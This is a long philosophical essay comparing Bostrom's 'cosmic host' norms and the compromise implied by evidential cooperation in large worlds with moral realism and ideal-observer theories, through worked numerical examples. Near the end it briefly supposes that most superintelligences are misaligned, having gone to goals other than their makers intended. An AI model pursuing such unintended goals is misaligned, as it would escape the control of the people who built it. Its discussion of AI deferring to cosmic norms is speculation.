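Agents might come to share values because they develop alike. Perhaps sufficiently enlightened individuals end up wanting the same things, or advanced societies with AI advisers and the ability to redesign themselves are drawn towards the same values. Bostrom even allows that nearly all civilisations that fail to give their AIs the intended goals might fail in the same direction, producing AIs that agree with each other. In each case final values would converge, which trade can't bring about. But Bostrom says only that these possibilities might be true for all we know.

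The members might also coordinate despite starting with different values. If they interact, norms could develop as they do among people; otherwise, each could predict the others' choices and base its own on those predictions. One member might then care how a stranger behaves only because a second member is predicting that stranger's behavior and will act accordingly. Even enemies might support a common norm, as two countries at war may both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop fighting.

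Norms that come from coordination raise the question of how much say each party has. Bostrom lists some conceivable rules:

- one vote per person, per country or per civilisation
- one vote per joule of free energy, or per elementary computing operation
- more votes for civilisations that came earlier
- more votes for more powerful civilisations
- more votes for civilisations with certain kinds of preferences

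Bostrom doesn't choose a rule for how much influence each member should have. He argues that a newcomer shouldn't insist on the rule it finds fairest, since the cosmic order as a whole would determine how much influence each member may have. He adds that the norms might reflect resources or power rather than a count of preferences, or might be distilled from ideals that the members share. Deferring to the existing order is sensible advice for a newcomer, but it can't help the first members of the cosmic host, who have no such order to defer to.

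### Three routes to a norm, and what blocks them

A March 2026 analysis on LessWrong, introduced in the forum post *What can we say about the cosmic host*, reconstructs Bostrom's assumptions as a ladder in which each rung depends on those below:

1. Some version of rationality is a useful guide to how aliens and superintelligences behave.
2. Some of them can coordinate on a large scale.
3. They have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole.
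4. Some of these preferences bind us morally, or give us prudential reasons to comply.
5. A superintelligence could discover what they are.

The third rung may be weaker than it looks. Advanced civilisations might hide from each other, leave others alone on principle, or shut down for billions of years until the universe is cool enough for efficient computing. If most did, the host would be a small minority, and others would have less reason to follow its preferences.

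The analysis then describes three routes by which norms could form. Each depends on conditions that may not hold:

| Route | How norms would form | What would block them |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Civilisations meet, then negotiate, trade or fight until rules emerge | One side dominates, or nobody can make credible commitments over interstellar distances |
| Influence | Civilisations shape what happens in regions they don't control, through policies settled in advance | The same problems, or conquest turns out to be cheaper than influence |
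| Acausal coordination | Civilisations that can't communicate infer each other's policies and choose their own accordingly | Their decision theories are incompatible, or their reasoning is too weakly correlated |

Dominance matters because the analysis doesn't count a rule as a norm if it holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no loss to itself. If civilisations have contact only at the edges of their territory, they may also be able to enforce only what they can verify there, and not what happens deep inside.

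Agents in separate universes can use only the third route, which the analysis describes as the most speculative. It requires the same correlation between different minds as ECL. Norms may help in one respect, because "don't steal" is much easier to guess than the weights in a sum of everyone's utilities. But the more varied the agents are, the fewer norms can apply to all of them, and those few may be too general to settle much.

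### An inhabited region

Suppose one civilisation, the Builders, wants to turn an inhabited region into computers, and another, the Keepers, wants it left as it is. On a scale that everyone accepts, conversion is worth 10 to the Builders and preservation is worth 6 to the Keepers.

A compromise utility function always gives an answer once it has weights. If only the two civilisations count, with equal weight, the Builders win by 10 to 6. If the Keepers have more than 62.5% of the weight, the region survives. It also survives if the inhabitants count equally as a third party and value their survival at 5, because 6 + 5 is more than 10. But agents may disagree about the weights, including whether the inhabitants should have any.

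With a norm of respecting boundaries, nobody needs the numbers. But the result depends on who has a boundary that counts:

| Whose boundaries count | May the Builders convert the region? |
|---|---|
| Every living thing, down to single cells | No, but then they may not cut down a tree either |
| Beings who can give or refuse consent | Not if the inhabitants refuse, though most animals have no protection |
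| Agents who can coordinate with other civilisations | Yes, if the inhabitants aren't advanced enough |
| Whichever civilisation controls the region | Yes, if the Builders control it, and the Keepers may not stop them |

Critch's writings give some support to every row. His list of boundaries runs from cell membranes to national borders. Respecting a boundary requires consent, and his definition of stealing covers only agents capable of mutual coordination. He would presumably oppose the conversion if the inhabitants were a civilisation, since he proposes as a cosmic Schelling answer that it's bad for one civilisation to destroy another. He also proposes that it's bad to exclude a class of intelligent systems permanently from the set of potential partners. Together these answers cover any inhabitants whom the Builders recognise as intelligent, but they don't apply to a region that contains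 only forests and deer.

Suppose the region does contain only forests and deer, and lies inside the Builders' borders. The norm now protects the Builders, because Keepers who intervened would be crossing a border without consent. The Keepers' wish to see the region preserved gets no more weight than a wish about how strangers dress. Suppose also that the Builders could use an empty region instead, which would be worth 8 to them rather than 10. Preserving the original region is worth 6 to the Keepers, so the compromise function with equal weights selects the empty region, because 8 + 6 = 14 is more than 10. A boundary norm gives the Builders no reason to switch unless the Keepers offer them something worth more than the 2 they would lose. Critch also expects a norm in favour of mutually beneficial trade, so the two might still reach such a deal, but under the boundary norm the Keepers would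 have to compensate the Builders.

If the Keepers and the Builders are in different universes, neither can cross the other's border, so a boundary norm between them has almost nothing to regulate. The important issue is how each civilisation treats the beings within its own reach, whose standing is in dispute.

Adopting one of Bostrom's voting rules wouldn't resolve the case either, unless the parties first decided who counts. Say the Builders have 2 billion members and 90% of the energy, while the Keepers have 8 billion members and 10%. The Keepers would win and save the region if each person had one vote, but the Builders would win and doom it if each joule carried one vote. One vote per civilisation would produce a tie, which the region's inhabitants would break in their own favour if they counted as a civilisation.

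A norm of caution does a little better. The LessWrong analysis lists, as a candidate norm that very different agents might share, preferring reversible options and avoiding the irreversible destruction of value. The Builders can convert the region later, but they can't bring its inhabitants back, so they have a reason to wait if they are unsure whether the inhabitants matter. Builders who are certain that deer don't matter have no such reason, because by their standards they would be destroying nothing of value.

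## How this differs from the convergence moral realists expect

If moral realism is true, moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so the Builders could be wrong that deer don't matter, just as they could be wrong about the age of a star. Some realists hope that civilisations will reach the same answers to moral questions if they think carefully enough. That sounds like ECL's compromise, because in both cases agents who started far apart end up with one standard.

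Moral realists hope that inquirers who are well informed, reason well and have enough time will come to share moral beliefs because those beliefs track moral facts. Agreement for some other reason would not be the convergence they hope for. Suppose every lasting civilisation condemned theft, but only because civilisations that tolerate theft collapse. They would all agree, and they might be right, but the wrongness of theft would not explain their agreement.

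Moral realism alone doesn't imply convergence. A fact can exist without anyone ever finding it out, such as how many dinosaurs were alive on a particular morning. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Michael Smith (2024) accepts Sarah McGrath's point that moral realism is possible without convergence. But he thinks realists like himself can't take this position, because they hold that moral facts give everyone reasons to act, whatever they want.

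### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Agents who agree about what is right may still not do it. Internalists about moral judgement hold that anyone who believes stealing is wrong is at least somewhat more reluctant to steal, while externalists hold that someone can believe this and be no more reluctant. An externalist can therefore expect a superintelligent paperclip maximiser to learn every moral truth and go on making paperclips. An internalist has to say either that the AI would start to care about doing what is right, or that it would never really hold the moral beliefs.

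Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about how good the long-term future might be, includes motivation in its definition of convergence. In "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", most people with power come to understand correctly what makes the future good, and this understanding significantly motivates them. They must want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Alice doesn't meet this condition if she helps the poor because she thinks it is best but would carry on unchanged after learning that something else was better.

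Forethought considers this kind of convergence more likely if realism is true, but far from guaranteed. The moral truth might strike most people as weird or even alien. If moral beliefs motivate people to act on them, people may avoid learning truths that would make them act against their own interests, much as they avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. If they don't, people may learn the truth and ignore it. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, an early and unsigned draft, adds that human preferences owe a lot to monkeys having developed higher intelligence, rather than bees, lobsters or tigers. It would be lucky if our preferences were close enough to the correct ones to lead us to them when those of other species weren't.

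If moral realism is false, what morality requires is closer to what people want, but there is also less reason to expect different people to reach the same moral views. Forethought focuses on subjectivism, the view that what is right depends on someone's preferences, perhaps after ideal reflection. To converge, even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Forethought sees no reason why people with different starting points should all answer such questions in the same way if there are no moral facts to settle them.

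It therefore casts doubt on the common view that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs. Shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same precise answers. More likely, either hardly anyone converges, or something about the world itself leads very different beings to the same view.

### Whether rational agents would want the same things

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith tried to connect moral facts to motivation by defining them in terms of desires. Roughly, you have a reason to do something if all fully rational agents would want it done in your circumstances. Such agents have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, deliberate correctly, and have coherent desires. Smith's account would require their final values to converge, which ECL doesn't.

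A passage quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, a post on LessWrong, distinguishes responses that *track* independent facts about reasons from responses that *constitute* those facts. A typical realist holds that ideal agents all oppose cruelty because it is wrong, while Smith holds that it is wrong because they would all oppose it. His morality therefore depends on agreement among all *possible* rational agents, not just those that exist. Even if everyone who exists wanted only as much pleasure as possible, he says, that would be an arbitrary fact, because everyone might have wanted something else.

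Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, explains that Smith counts tastes as part of a person's circumstances, so rational agents can differ in taste and still converge. Smith prefers beer to wine, and someone who prefers wine need not be any less rational. Smith can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to the wine bar. But not all preferences are like tastes. Sobel quotes the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. For desires to converge fully, rational agents would have to agree about which preferences are mere tastes, and also share all their ideals, including personal ones such as whether to dress fashionably.

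Smith claims that reasons require convergence and that we can be fairly confident it would happen. Sobel argues that he has justified neither claim. If reasons required convergence and rational agents turned out to disagree, you would have no reason to avoid pain. Smith's evidence that convergence would happen is that moral argument tends to produce agreement. Sobel replies that much of this agreement arose among people who already shared a moral education, or because those who might have objected couldn't. Smith needs agreement among all possible agents, however different they were at the start. If agreement among actual humans were enough, we could "make ourselves right by killing dissenters". Forethought makes a similar point about present-day agreement. Two people who leave the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but that is little evidence of where they would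 be after 100 miles.

Derek Parfit expressed a more cautious hope in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He wrote that belief in God had prevented moral reasoning from developing freely, that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage, and that we could not yet predict whether everyone would come to agree, as they do in mathematics. Smith shared this hope, but Sobel points out that it weakens the argument from history, because so much past agreement relied on religious authority. Parfit and Smith also disagreed about what makes desires rational. Smith says that Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) criticises the idea that desires are under rational pressure to become more general, coherent and unified.

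*Convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) offers another defence of Smith, which resembles Parfit's comparison with mathematics. It argues that we have as much reason to expect convergence among maximally coherent sets of desires as among maximally coherent sets of a priori beliefs (beliefs about what we can know by reflection alone). But mathematicians can also check each other's proofs, and it is hard to see an equivalent for desires.

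Smith now says that his original argument for convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each consider the other's premises carefully and reject them. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, while Shcanlon becomes a contractualist, who bases morality on principles that people could justify to each other. We could say which of them reasoned badly only if we already knew what is worth wanting, but we were supposed to learn that from their agreement.

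Smith now argues for a weaker conclusion. He claims that ideal agents must want everyone to be able to pursue their desires, and must want not to interfere when others do so, because otherwise they would be less reliable at doing what they have most reason to do. They can otherwise want whatever they like. The result resembles Critch's norm of respecting boundaries, except that Smith thinks these desires are part of what makes an agent ideal. But he admits that his argument leaves the weights of helping and not interfering extremely vague, and he expects people will still need to agree on social rules to make them precise. So even this kind of convergence may be incomplete without a compromise.

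### What separates the two kinds of agreement

The realist's convergence and the compromise that ECL supports differ in four ways:

| Question | Realist convergence | ECL's compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Why do agents agree? | They have discovered the same moral facts | Each expects to get more of what it already wants |
| Do their final values change? | They may, if moral beliefs motivate | They don't have to |
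| Does the result depend on which agents exist? | No | Yes, because their goals and numbers affect the weights |
| Is an agent who stays out making a mistake? | Yes, if it rejects the moral facts | Only if it would have gained by joining |

Tegmark's multiverse would contain every possible agent, so it is less clear there that the compromise depends on which agents exist. Its members couldn't have been different, but it would still depend on how much each one counts. Smith's convergence avoids this problem, because nobody needs to weight agents who all want the same thing.

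The two views also differ on what is wrong with deviating from the shared morality. For a moral realist, an agent who deviates is mistaken about what is right. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Acausal normalcy* writes that ECL implies one optimal compromise morality, and that anyone who deviates from it misses out on gains from moral trade. On this account, an agent with nothing to gain from trade could deviate without being mistaken about anything.

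Smith rejects Gilbert Harman's account of morality for a similar reason. Harman limits moral obligations to people who share intentions to cooperate, so powerful, selfish people who don't need to cooperate would have no obligations. Whether ECL is a form of morality or only of prudence is still disputed.

### If most civilisations valued cruelty

Suppose there are 100 civilisations, each with one region, and 90 of them value cruelty for its own sake. A region can hold either an arena, where captives suffer, or a monument. Each of the 90 values every arena at 3 and every monument at 2.5, in any region. Each of the other ten values every arena at −4 and doesn't care about monuments. The captives can't join any compromise. Without a deal, the 90 build 90 arenas and the ten leave their regions empty.

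If every civilisation has equal weight, an arena adds 90 × 3 − 10 × 4 = 230 to the compromise function and a monument adds 90 × 2.5 = 225, so all 100 regions would hold arenas. The ten civilisations that dislike arenas would refuse to join, because this is worse for them than no deal.

But they would accept other deals, such as one in which the ten build monuments and the 90 replace some of their arenas with monuments. Without a deal, each of the 90 gets 90 × 3 = 270. With *x* arenas and 100 − *x* monuments, each gets 250 + 0.5*x*, which is at least 270 only if *x* is at least 40. Any deal that everyone accepts therefore keeps between 40 and 90 arenas. If each civilisation counts as a player, the Nash bargaining solution keeps 85.

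Now suppose that only 20 of the 100 civilisations value cruelty. Without a deal, they build 20 arenas, but 24 monuments would be worth just as much to them. The Nash solution gives them 100 monuments and no arenas. So the compromise goes from 85 arenas to none just because fewer civilisations want them.

For the realist, whether arenas are wrong doesn't depend on how many civilisations want them. If cruelty is wrong, all 90 civilisations that want arenas are mistaken, and they would still be mistaken if the other ten joined them. A realist among the ten can accept the deal, because 85 arenas are better than 90. But she would see it as a way to prevent five wrongs, while someone who identifies morality with the compromise would have to say that the remaining 85 arenas are right. If her region were the best place for an arena, the compromise might require her to build one. In effect, the compromise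 treats the desire for cruelty as a matter of preference, the way Gibbard treats a taste for spinach.

A defender could reply that the relevant desires are the ones the civilisations would have if they were fully informed and their desires were coherent. Perhaps the 90 have never vividly imagined what the captives feel. But as Smith now accepts, informed and coherent agents need not want the same things, so some might still want cruelty. And if ideal reflection did turn every possible agent against cruelty, it would explain their agreement without any bargaining.

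Another reply is that moral truth is relative. In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Bostrom (2022) imagines two communities, each with the norm that everybody ought to favour that community exclusively. These norms seem to contradict each other, but if the communities are fairly separate, each can say that its word "ought" refers to its own norms and that the other community means something else, which Bostrom writes as "ought*". Likewise, the arenas could be right by the standards of a mostly cruel cosmos and wrong by the standards of a mostly kind one. But then nobody can say that the 90 are mistaken, only that they use a different standard, and the same compromise would no longer be the correct morality in every possible cosmos.

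The draft on moral convergence also mentions that if morality is whatever we would converge on, and we can affect what that is, then, oddly, we can make something right by causing convergence on it. In the example, if the 90 could get rid of the ten, arenas in all 100 regions would become right.

Bostrom also suggests that one might reject a supposed moral norm if it doesn't come close to serving the function of morality, which is, very broadly, to regulate and harmonise social interactions. This wouldn't rule out the arenas, because the deal harmonises relations between the civilisations that made it, even though the captives, who were never party to it, lose out.

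### Three grounds for respecting cosmic norms

In his paper on the cosmic host, Bostrom gives three possible moral grounds for respecting cosmic norms, besides the prudential reasons. One way to distinguish them is to ask what would follow if the host had adopted the opposite norms.

On the *constitutive* ground, cosmic norms, or idealised versions of them, are part of what morality is. If these norms had been different, different things would have been right. In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Bostrom describes how this might work in a human society. He identifies moral norms with the rules that would describe people's praise and blame if we idealised them slightly, for example by correcting obvious factual errors. He concludes that moral realism may be true on some definitions.

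Bostrom idealises people's views only slightly, because people who would forgive you after a million years of reflection may still condemn you today. A slight idealisation would correct the 90 civilisations if they valued cruelty only because they thought the captives felt nothing, but probably not if they know what the captives feel and enjoy it. Bostrom also allows for a "higher morality" by which a dissenter could be right even if her slightly idealised community still disagreed with her.

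On the *derivative* ground, we should respect cosmic norms because we already have moral reasons to defer or cooperate. Bostrom's example is a sleeping compartment on a train, where the other passengers have all asked to keep the window open. You may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to get your way. If they had asked for it to be closed, you would have had a reason to close it. Either way, your reason depends on the principle that you should respect other passengers' wishes, and their agreement about the window doesn't make this principle true. The principle may have limits, since it would hardly require you to help them torture somebody in the next compartment.

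The *epistemic* ground assumes that moral truth is largely independent of what anyone agrees to. Bostrom asks why humans, with our idiosyncratic evolution and troubled history, would be better at finding it than the average member of the cosmic host, which far surpasses us in almost every other field of knowledge. We might therefore do well to defer to the host's opinions about morality, as far as we can guess them. If the host held the opposite opinions, that would be evidence for them, but it wouldn't make them true.

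Only the constitutive ground makes agreement the source of moral truth. On the epistemic ground, agreement is evidence of moral truth, and how strong that evidence is depends on how the agreement was reached. If ten doctors independently make the same diagnosis, their agreement is good evidence about the patient, but a diagnosis they reach by bargaining over their disagreements is much weaker evidence. Similarly, a bargain among the members of the host would mainly be evidence about what they want and how much power they have. Even independent agreement among them would be evidence of moral truth only if they were good at discovering it. *What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that Bostrom's assumption that advanced AIs and aliens would come to think alike needs better support.

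### Why compromise is a separate route

Forethought treats compromise separately because it can work even if most people never accept the correct moral view. Suppose most people want a future that seems good by common-sense standards, while a small group of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians could have every other reachable galaxy. Both groups would get nearly everything they want without anyone changing their values.

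Forethought finds partial convergence combined with trade more realistic than widespread convergence. It would be enough for a minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, to find the correct view, be motivated to act on it, and trade with everyone else. One author had thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be, but he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10% after considering the essay's arguments.

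Trade can fail where convergence would succeed. If everyone with power would discover what is good and want to pursue it, then even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating an excellent future. Trade works only if somebody with the correct view has something to bargain with, which is less likely if only a few people hold power. Similarly, a compromise among distant civilisations will include what is truly good only if some of them want it or happen to want things that promote it.

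Partial agreement doesn't necessarily make trade easier. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but want people to worship different gods, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob may each gain more from trading with Claudia than with each other, because no single act of worship can serve both their ideals.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless someone who does care hands over resources. Forethought warns that carrying out even a small share of such threats could destroy most of the future's value, particularly if bad things count for more than good ones. Widespread convergence would make threats less likely, because few people would be willing to mistreat animals to get what they want.

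## How this differs from ideal-observer theories

Moral realists can say that the 90 cruel civilisations are mistaken, but they have to explain how a moral claim can be true if nobody's attitudes make it true. Ideal-observer theories offer a way to condemn the arenas without having to explain this. According to the encyclopedia entry *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, they explain the truth of moral judgements by what an ideal observer would approve or disapprove of. The observer is a hypothetical judge who knows all the relevant facts and favours nobody. The arenas are wrong if this judge would disapprove of them, no matter how many civilisations want them.

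ECL's compromise rests on attitudes, as an ideal-observer theory does, and its supporters also want it to be impartial. But the compromise adds up the wishes of many agents who each want their own way, whereas an ideal-observer theory relies on a judge with nothing to gain.

### Firth's observer and Brandt's objection

The best-known modern version is Roderick Firth's, from his 1952 article "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer". For Firth, calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly with approval. He gives the observer traits that we look for in a good moral judge:

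- The observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts, so no verdict rests on a factual mistake. Including ethical facts would make the definition circular, because the observer would already have to know what is right.
- The observer is omnipercipient, meaning able to imagine everything vividly, including how it feels to be each person involved. You can know the death toll of a famine without picturing what it is like to starve.
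- The observer is disinterested, with no personal stake in the outcome.
- The observer is dispassionate, without the jealousy or infatuation that might distort a verdict about a particular person.
- The observer is consistent, and reacts to the same case in the same way every time.
- In other respects the observer is a normal person.

Firth thought that any plausible description of the observer would be a "partial description of God". Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, objects that such an observer is too remote from human sensibilities. We can't easily find out how it would react, and it's unclear why its reactions should bind or motivate us.

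Richard Brandt, who according to Kawall embraced the ideal-observer approach in his early work, raised a different problem in 1955. Two observers could have all these traits and still react differently. For example, they might consider whether a murderer who has sincerely reformed and is dying in prison should be allowed to go home. Both know everything about the crime, can imagine what the victim and the prisoner went through, and have no connection to either. One approves and the other disapproves because one is more inclined to mercy and the other to retribution. Nothing on Firth's list determines how strong these inclinations should be, and normal people differ in them.

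We could try to restore agreement by giving the observer more traits. Campbell (2018) wants the observer to be benevolent as well as informed and rational, and *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* (2001) argues that ideal-observer theory should borrow from virtue theory. Benevolence might settle the prisoner's case, but two benevolent observers could still disagree about whether to treat one person who is very ill or five who are slightly ill. If we keep adding traits until the observers agree, we are choosing the traits for the answers they lead to. Ben-Moshe points out that we can't define the observer as someone who gets the right answers, because the observer is supposed to explain what makes an answer right.

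Another option is to make rightness relative to the observer, so that releasing the prisoner is right by the standards of merciful observers and wrong by the standards of retributive ones. The drawback is that people who argue about the release may no longer be contradicting each other. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's absolutist version partly because it can explain genuine disagreement. Ben-Moshe finds a more limited relativism in the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith, who noted that manners admired in Russia would seem rude at the French court. On Ben-Moshe's reading, each society has its own impartial spectator, but a universal spectator limits what any society may approve of, ruling out slavery and genocide.

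Firth's formula also allows gaps, meaning moral questions that have no answer. If ideal observers are divided about the release, it is false that every ideal observer would approve and false that every ideal observer would disapprove. The question of the release then has no answer, though other moral questions still do. Ben-Moshe cites Thomas Carson, who wrote in 1984 that if ideal observers agreed about only some issues, the theory would support a position between objectivism and extreme relativism. Accepting gaps seems to me the reply that concedes the least if there are few of them, but nobody knows how many there would be.

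### Where the impartiality comes from

Firth makes the observer impartial by definition. An observer who favours his brother isn't disinterested, so his reactions don't count. Firth can say that he is only describing what we already expect of a moral judge, but this gives a partial person no reason to care what the observer thinks.

ECL does give agents that don't start out impartial a reason to weigh other agents' goals. Even a paperclip maximiser can give weight to other goals, because doing so is evidence that other agents give weight to paperclips. Oesterheld calls the result an "impartially weighted sum", but whether the weighting is impartial depends on the agents' circumstances.

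Firth openly assumes that the ideal observer is impartial, while ECL has to assume part of its impartiality through updatelessness or the choice of weights, unless the agents are similarly placed to begin with. Suppose that several villages share a river, and each takes what it wants before the water reaches the next. An ideal observer, who lives in none of them, would presumably want them all to have enough, but the villagers care only about their own supply. As with Oesterheld's list of players, each village has reason to leave some water if none knows how far upstream it is. A village that knows it is at the spring has reason to share only if it is updateless, meaning that it follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its position. The villages therefore have to ignore their positions, much as Firth's observer has to have no stake.

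If it feels like anything to be a fish in a drying pool, an omnipercipient observer knows what it feels like and can react to it. The fish count in the villages' compromise only if some villagers care about them. Ben-Moshe describes a similar danger in Adam Smith's theory. Slaveholders might take "all concerned" to mean all other slaveholders, so the universal spectator has to consider all the people an action affects. ECL instead considers everyone who cooperates.

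The compromise also includes wishes that few people would call moral. Oesterheld wants distant civilisations to be happy, which he regards as a moral preference, but he would also like them to be fascinating and beautiful, which he doesn't regard as moral. He argues that both kinds of preference should count if they guide an agent's choices. In Ben-Moshe's account, Adam Smith's spectator compares people's interests without merging their desires into a single system, whereas the compromise function does merge them.

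### What the agents would want after reflection

Brandt's objection still matters for ECL, even though ECL assumes that agents want different things. The compromise requires a utility function for each agent, and Oesterheld has to decide whether to base it on what the agent wants now or on what the agent would want after reflection.

What agents want now can be a poor guide. Oesterheld imagines a thirsty woman who asks to drink from Steve's glass, not knowing the water is poisoned. Steve shouldn't let her, because she wouldn't want the water if she knew. Some people who accept eating meat might likewise object to it if they knew more about animal minds and factory farms. Present preferences may also be incoherent. Oesterheld thinks human values evolved separately and are unlikely to form a coherent whole. If you prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, you have no utility function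 to contribute, so some idealisation is unavoidable.

But reflection can go wrong too. Some arguments persuade by trickery, and in the extreme case a text might hypnotise its readers. Even honest arguments can have different effects depending on their order. Oesterheld cites Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found in 2012 that order affects even philosophers' judgements about thought experiments. If people settle on a position early and then resist further arguments, there may be no single set of values they would reach.

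We can also be biased when we guess how others' views would change on reflection. Oesterheld is tempted to think that environmentalists who want to leave nature alone would change their minds if they learned more about the suffering of wild animals. He imagines an environmentalist thinking, in turn, that Oesterheld would love untouched nature if he spent more time contemplating it. A mother could likewise reason that everybody would put her son first if they knew him as well as she does.

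Oesterheld's solution is to idealise each agent's values in the way that agent would want, since this is evidence that others will treat your values as you want. This rule would also settle narrower questions. For example, someone may support legal cannabis but feel uncomfortable if their daughter smokes it. Oesterheld thinks only attitudes to distant things matter for ECL, but some people expect the difference between near and distant attitudes to disappear on reflection. Under his rule, it should disappear only for agents who would want it to. He admits this solves the problem only in theory, because finding out which procedures distant agents would approve of seems very difficult.

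### Why the choice of procedure matters

Ideal reflection may not settle what a person values, even in theory. "On the limits of idealized values" (Joe Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that what is valuable for you is what you would value after some ideal process of reflection. If a robot's code contains the goal of maximising paperclips, you can make the robot smarter and then check whether the goal is still there. Humans have no such explicit goal in code to check. Their values are tangled, and reflection is supposed to determine what those values amount to, so you can't choose a reflection procedure by checking that it leaves them unchanged.

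Carlsmith doubts that having all the information there is would be enough to make someone an ideal observer, because people who learn the same things in a different order may end up valuing different things. A mind that could hold all the information might also be unrecognisable. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors and can't explain the appeal to his present self. This version may have seen something precious or may have gone wrong, and it's not clear what would make one of these true rather than the other.

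Oesterheld lets agents choose their own procedure, which raises other difficulties. You may be as torn about how to reflect as about what to value. If you want a colleague to suffer and also want to be rid of that desire, it isn't obvious why the desire about a desire should take priority. You might also choose a bad procedure. You could ask which procedure you would choose after reflecting properly, but then you would have to say what proper reflection is. Endorsing the procedure afterwards isn't enough either, because someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would probably be glad of the brainwashing.

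*Should we expect moral convergence?* argues that an objective standard for reflection would be as mysterious as the moral facts it was meant to replace. According to the draft, if people's own preferences set the standard instead, different people would likely reach radically different results, since some value consistency and others don't.

Carlsmith allows that different procedures might converge, and he expects at least some patterns in their results. For example, none of the people he could plausibly become would devote everything to eating bricks. But this kind of agreement still leaves many questions unsettled.

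### One civilisation, two routes

A civilisation might be torn between two views about creating people. Total utilitarians think adding happy people makes the world better. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, and creating a happy person isn't an improvement in itself.

The civilisation's philosophers will consider two puzzles. The policy puzzle is a choice between two plans for the distant future. People will have better lives under one plan, but they will be different people from those born under the other, so neither plan is better for anyone. The crowding puzzle compares a small population with wonderful lives to an enormous one whose lives are barely worth living but whose total wellbeing is greater.

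If they begin with the policy puzzle, they decide that wellbeing matters no matter whose it is. That commits them to reluctantly preferring the enormous population in the crowding puzzle, and they become total utilitarians. If they begin with the crowding puzzle, the enormous population appals them, and they decide that extra people don't make the world better. They then accept that neither plan in the policy puzzle is better, and they end up with a person-affecting view. On both routes they know the same facts, hear the same arguments and make no obvious blunder.

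Now suppose that a distant partner who cares only about art controls a region where many people are sick. She can bring in settlers, whose wellbeing would add up to 10 units, or cure the sick, which would add 2 units, or fill the region with art. The settlers would make some art of their own, and the sick would make a little if she cured them. Here are the values if doing nothing counts as 0, each party's favourite option counts as 1, and both parties have equal weight:

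| Use of the region | Civilisation, if total utilitarian | Civilisation, if person-affecting | Partner | Sum, if total utilitarian | Sum, if person-affecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Cure | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Art | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So whether the partner should bring in settlers or cure the sick depends on which puzzle philosophers in another universe happened to discuss first.

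She can't know which it was, so she might split the civilisation's weight equally between the two views. Settlers then get 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the cure gets 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. Art is worth nothing to the civilisation on either view, but it still gets 1, so she fills the region with art.

### Whether large numbers help

Suppose instead that a million civilisations are torn in this way, and that each considers the puzzles in a random order. About 500,000 will become total utilitarians, give or take 500. The partner can't predict what any one of them will conclude, but she knows almost exactly how much support each view has. If there are many regions, some better suited to settlers and others to cures, supporters of both views can get much of what they want.

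Oesterheld's picture of the multiverse supports this. He suspects that religions on Earth combine particular values partly by historical accident, and that in a large enough multiverse other civilisations developed the combinations ours missed.

But averaging removes only the differences due to chance. If a way of reflecting favours one of the views, it can do so in all million civilisations at once. Suppose these civilisations have half the weight in the partner's decision and lovers of art have the other half. If 30% of the civilisations end up as total utilitarians, she should cure the sick. At 50% she should make art, and at 70% she should bring in settlers. Chance won't move the share from 50% to 70%, but a different procedure might. She could average over procedures as well, but she would first have to decide how much each one counts, and that again depends on what makes reflection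 good.

The harm from a poor estimate depends partly on how values are distributed. Oesterheld considers two possibilities. If the values of evolved agents fill one compact region, a small error means you benefit slightly different cooperators than you intended. If their values form small clusters with empty space between them, a small error may mean you benefit nobody.

Even the compact picture is only partly reassuring, because similar-looking views can favour very different worlds. *Should we expect moral convergence?* compares total utilitarianism with critical-level utilitarianism, on which a new life makes the world better only if its wellbeing exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the most resource-efficient way to produce wellbeing is to create lives worth 1 each. A trillion such lives would add a trillion units of value on the total view but subtract a trillion on the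 critical-level view.

If ideal observers were divided between these two views, Firth's theory would give no answer, but the compromise still would. If that answer is that the partner should bring in settlers, she can't tell from it whether most civilisations would favour settlers however those civilisations reflected, or only because of the procedure she chose.

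## How far the compromise would favour human values

The compromise can contain only what its members want. If most of them want something close to what humans want, humans would lose little by serving it. But humans would have to devote much of their part of the world to projects they don't care about if most members want paperclips, or things we have no words for. Nobody can survey the members, so any estimate of what they want has to start from how minds come to have goals.

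### The argument from social evolution

The LessWrong commenter who expected trade among superintelligences to lead to one utility function also gave a reason to think that humans would like it:

1. Civilisations of social organisms built most of the superintelligences in the multiverse.
2. The moralities of such civilisations generalise basic social instincts, such as tit for tat (cooperate first, then treat others as they last treated you).
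3. Some of the superintelligences have the goals that their makers intended, so they share these moralities.
4. Most are misaligned, meaning that they ended up with other goals, but those could be nearly anything and therefore "cancel out".
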